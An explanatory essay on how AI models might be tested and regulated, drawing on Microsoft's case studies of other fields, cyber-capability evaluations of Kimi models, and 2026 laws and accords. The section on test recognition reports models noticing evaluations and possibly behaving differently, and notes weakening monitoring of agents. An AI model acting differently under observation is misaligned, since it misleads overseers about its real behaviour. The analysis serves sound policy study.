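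Published model weights are more like the edited mosquito than like a familiar food. Both can spread across borders and are hard to withdraw, so they should be reviewed before release. If anything, the comparison understates the risk from weights, because mosquitoes, as Charo pointed out, can't fly very far.

People concerned with biological weapons have raised a related objection in Charo's field. A reply to one of her articles, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulating Genetic Research and Applications*, argued that security policy has to anticipate threats that may emerge as the science advances. The American system already does some of this. An experiment's use of biotechnology triggers review by a biosafety committee before any product exists, so it is too simple to say that the United States regulates only the uses of genome editing.

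Governments have begun to examine AI models in a similar way. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. They tested how far it could get in exploiting 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did far worse than the leading American models but better than any earlier model with published weights. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

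Moonshot went further with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Before releasing the weights, it removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 percent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures. Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

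The safeguard was fairly modest, lowering the score by only 9.5 points. According to InternetUA, Moonshot said the filtered model was still better at cyberattacks than the previous version. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

The use matters even here, because the skill that helps an attacker break into a program also helps its owner find the flaw first. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software. Testing the model can measure the skill, but it can't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Moonshot had to decide how much of the skill to remove without knowing which side would benefit more.

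Microsoft's position is compatible with this objection, and its AI Red Team tests both models and systems. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, said on Microsoft's podcast that the team tries to break products before they ship and adapts its tests to the data and tools each system can reach. She is also responsible for testing models for dangerous capabilities. In the podcast's closing episode, Craig Deckard said that AI would "certainly" need evaluation at both levels.

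## What does Microsoft recommend for AI testing rules, and do the cases support it?

Microsoft's main finding, as it wrote when it launched the case studies, is that designing a testing regime "always" means trading some policy goals, such as safety, against others, such as efficiency or innovation. Experts from all eight fields also said that early choices matter because they are hard to scale down or undo later. Baker said such choices continue to reflect the moment when policymakers made them.

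Drug approval fits the finding well, since the FDA's veto produces good evidence but delays some drugs and discourages others. But the word "always" in the finding is probably too strong, because a test that shows buyers a product works can make the product safer and help it sell. Microsoft expects reliable evaluation to bring AI into more uses, including high-risk ones.

The warning about early choices is harder to apply. Microsoft writes of scaling rules down, which suggests that it worries mainly about starting too strictly. But lax rules can last just as long. The 1938 drug law required no proof that a drug worked, and Congress added that requirement only in 1962. A government that expects its first AI rules to last still has to decide whether it would rather risk making them too strict or too lax.

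### Three choices in designing a testing regime

In the closing episode of Microsoft's podcast, Craig Deckard reduced the differences between the fields to three choices:

- whether a test decides if a product may enter the market, or informs the people who manage its risks
- how much weight to put on testing before deployment and how much on monitoring afterwards
- how rigid or adaptive to make the rules.

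Drug regulation and cybersecurity are near opposite ends of all three scales. In cybersecurity, much of the testing happens after release and defences keep changing.

Each choice affects the others. If a product must pass a test before it can be sold, companies will want to know in advance what counts as a pass, which makes the rules more rigid. Work after the sale may then be neglected, as post-market studies of drugs have been. But a regulator can combine strict consequences with some flexibility. The FDA keeps its veto over AI medical devices while letting companies plan later changes to the software. A bank supervisor can write a new imaginary recession for each stress test and still make a bank hold more capital if it does badly.

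Craig Deckard wanted work both before and after deployment, with a deliberate decision about who does each. She also favoured adaptive testing of each use alongside testing of the technology itself. She didn't say whether an AI test should decide market entry.

### Rigor, standardization and interpretability

Microsoft also named three qualities that make a test reliable enough to use in governance. Rigor means defining what the test measures and why it matters, and measuring it in a scientifically valid way. Standardization means following an accepted method and reporting results in an accepted form. Interpretability means that readers can tell what a result means for their decision and where it stops applying. The term here does not refer to understanding a model's inner workings.

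Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot on 1,000 questions from a medical exam and it passes 980 of them. The test measures how well it answers medical questions as examiners phrase them, but patients leave out symptoms, misremember doses and ask about the wrong thing. A rigorous tester would first decide whether to measure medical knowledge or the safety of the advice patients receive, and then choose the questions accordingly.

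The score also depends on the test method. A tester might let the chatbot try each question three times and count a pass if any answer is right. A chatbot with a 73 percent chance of being right on each independent try would then score about 98 percent, because the chance of three wrong answers is 0.27³, or roughly 2 percent. But patients usually ask only once. Without a standard that fixes the number of tries, a buyer could easily prefer this chatbot to a better one that was given a single try per question.

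Even a valid score from a standard method needs interpreting. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of what patients will ask, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. For a service that answers 100,000 questions a day, that is about 1,300 to 3,100 bad answers. Whether this is tolerable depends on which answers are bad. If 50 of the test questions describe emergencies, and all 20 failures are among them, the chatbot failed 40 percent of the emergency questions. The company might then limit it to routine questions and direct anyone with chest pain to an ambulance service. But the company still wouldn't know how the chatbot performs in another language or after the next update.

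The cases support all three demands. Praise from grateful customers was worthless as evidence that Banbar treated diabetes, and nuclear operators have to justify applying a factory test to equipment on site. But a regulator would want tests that meet these demands under either a strict or a lenient regime, so the demands don't help much in choosing between regimes. A hospital or a regulator could fully understand the chatbot's score and still disagree with the company about whether to use it.

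### What Microsoft wants companies and governments to do

Microsoft set out proposals in the June blog post and the closing podcast episode, before it published the white paper. The proposals are broad, and they focus more on making good tests available than on the legal consequences of failing one.

Craig Deckard thought that work on standards would speed up progress the most. Many organisations will never be able to design their own evaluations, but they could adopt a shared method and use its results. She drew partly on Minssen and Martin, who both recognised that small firms can't spend as much on testing as large ones. The argument is reasonable, although Baker's history of computer security shows that a field can work on standards for decades and still have only partial success. Craig Deckard wanted everyone from model developers to the companies deploying AI to help write the standards,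 but if small firms lack the capacity, large developers such as Microsoft will probably write much of them.

The case studies on genome editing and nanoscience offer the best support for Microsoft's call to evaluate complete systems as well as models. Craig Deckard acknowledged that testing sector by sector seems to take more time, but thought that testers might save some effort by working where they understand the risk. Microsoft hopes that each kind of evaluation will inform the other. If a hospital found that its chatbot confused two similar drug names, the model's developer could add a test for that mistake, and other companies using the model would benefit.

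The main proposal for governments is to work in partnership with industry. Craig Deckard praised the network of government AI institutes and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which mostly evaluate models. She thought Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot complemented them because it paired companies deploying AI applications with testers who could examine the effects in actual use. She also wanted public and private researchers to study how AI affects people in different cultures over time, which no single company is well placed to do. A pilot like Singapore's can develop methods for testing applications in use, but it is less informative about companies that would rather avoid scrutiny, since they are unlikely to volunteer.

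Her last proposal was to study which test results developers, deployers and users should share with each other. She thought that genome editing, nanotechnology and cybersecurity might offer answers. Microsoft already reports on its own practices under the Hiroshima framework, which she said was in its first round.

### Microsoft's interest in the answer

Microsoft chose the fields and would have to obey the rules it is discussing. On the podcast's website, Microsoft says that learning from other fields has helped shape its "contributions to public policy discussions". Its stake in the rules doesn't make its recommendations wrong, and some of them would cost it money, since it sells many of the systems it wants companies to evaluate.

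Still, neither the blog post nor the closing episode says whether a regulator should be able to block an AI product that fails a test. One would expect this omission given Microsoft's commercial interest, since the answer matters a great deal to a company about to release a product.

Microsoft's summary of the cases can't settle the question either. For example, it doesn't estimate how many deaths strict rules prevented or how many useful products they delayed. Even with those figures, comparing aviation with cybersecurity would confuse the effect of the rules with differences between the technologies, because aircraft designers, unlike software developers, don't face thousands of people probing their product for weaknesses every day. A better study would compare similar products under different rules, perhaps by following similar medical devices through a strict approval route and a lenient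 one.

### Should a regulator approve AI models?

Microsoft starts with the science of testing and expects better evaluations to guide deployment decisions and inform policy. But Carpenter argues that the FDA's veto gives companies a reason to pay for rigorous trials, which suggests that policy may have to come earlier.

The history of drugs offers some support for both. The streptomycin trial shows that scientists can develop a good method before a regulator demands it, but the American Medical Association couldn't make drug companies pay for clinical studies. Similarly, AI developers could know how to run a good test but decide not to pay for it.

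The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued for approval in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed applying features of the FDA's oversight to foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products. Developers would have to show that a model was safe enough before releasing it. Regulators would examine the evidence themselves, partly funded by industry fees, and scrutiny would continue after release.

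Although Carpenter defends the FDA, he and Carson Ezell identify several ways in which approval regulation fits the most advanced AI models badly in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). One problem is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions, and it isn't obvious which changes would need fresh approval. Another is that the harms are deeply uncertain, so it is hard to know what experiment to require. Even when a harm is known, testers may not be able to confirm directly that its rate is very low, as with catastrophic aircraft failures. Carpenter and Ezell add that harm from AI can spread and that many different actors take part in building and using a model. They think experience with other kinds of AI regulation, and better tests, could help with some of these problems.

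Microsoft would probably give a similar reply, since it says that frameworks must allow for "the limits of current science". If a government wrote today's chatbot tests into an approval law, companies might still be training models to pass them years after researchers had found better ones.

This is a good reason not to fix the test in law. It's a weaker objection to the veto, because a law can let a regulator refuse a product and still revise the evidence it asks for. A regulator would also need staff who understand the evidence. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, published in May 2026, Microsoft argues that testing for national security and large-scale public safety risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by government institutes and the agencies they work with. If that is right, a company can't fully judge those risks by itself, which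 supports a government role in testing but doesn't establish that a government should have a veto. Microsoft would also find it hard to object that officials know too little about these particular risks.

### When a model recognises the test

An AI model can pick up signs that it is in a test, such as an unlikely scenario, and may act differently as a result. An aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, although the people in a testing regime may behave differently under observation, as Boeing's inspectors could have done when the FAA was comparing their work with its own.

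The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to measure the effect of this awareness on the model's choices in its own audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that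 score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

The two percentages measure different things in different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show how often the model noticed a test and ignored it. Cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, or it might act recklessly because it believes the consequences aren't real. Until testers know which is more common, they can't tell whether a good result is too flattering or a bad one too harsh. If the invented medical chatbot took extra care because its 1,000 questions looked like an exam, patients would get worse answers than its score suggests.

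The car industry, which Microsoft didn't include among its eight fields, has a precedent for systems that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that behaviour into the software, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

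The Volkswagen case is an argument for monitoring after deployment, which Microsoft already supports. But AISI says developers typically monitor an advanced AI agent by having another review its actions and written reasoning, and the institute's testing indicates that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A regulator that put less weight on pre-deployment tests because models recognise them would therefore be relying more on a method that is also becoming less dependable.

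### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Some governments already require AI developers to test their models or at least report on the risks. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. In the United States, California's 2025 law SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, whereas drug companies must wait for the FDA to approve a new drug.

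The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 it published an accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, but Microsoft did not (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

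In May, Microsoft signed agreements with America's CAISI and Britain's AISI that put much of its 2025 advice into practice. Microsoft and CAISI are developing shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. Microsoft and AISI are studying how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft is also working with MLCommons, a non-profit that produces AI benchmarks, and with institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore on safety tests that cover more languages and cultures.

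CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI at the same time. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. This is serious outside testing, and some of it can take place in classified settings. But NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about a bad result.

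Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and let the government block training that was too risky. This veto would come earlier than the FDA's, which applies when a company wants to sell a drug. The earlier veto makes sense if a model could cause harm inside the company building it, before there is any product to approve.

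Anthropic would have to obey such a law too, so being subject to regulation doesn't by itself stop a company from proposing a veto. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that by the start of December his proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.
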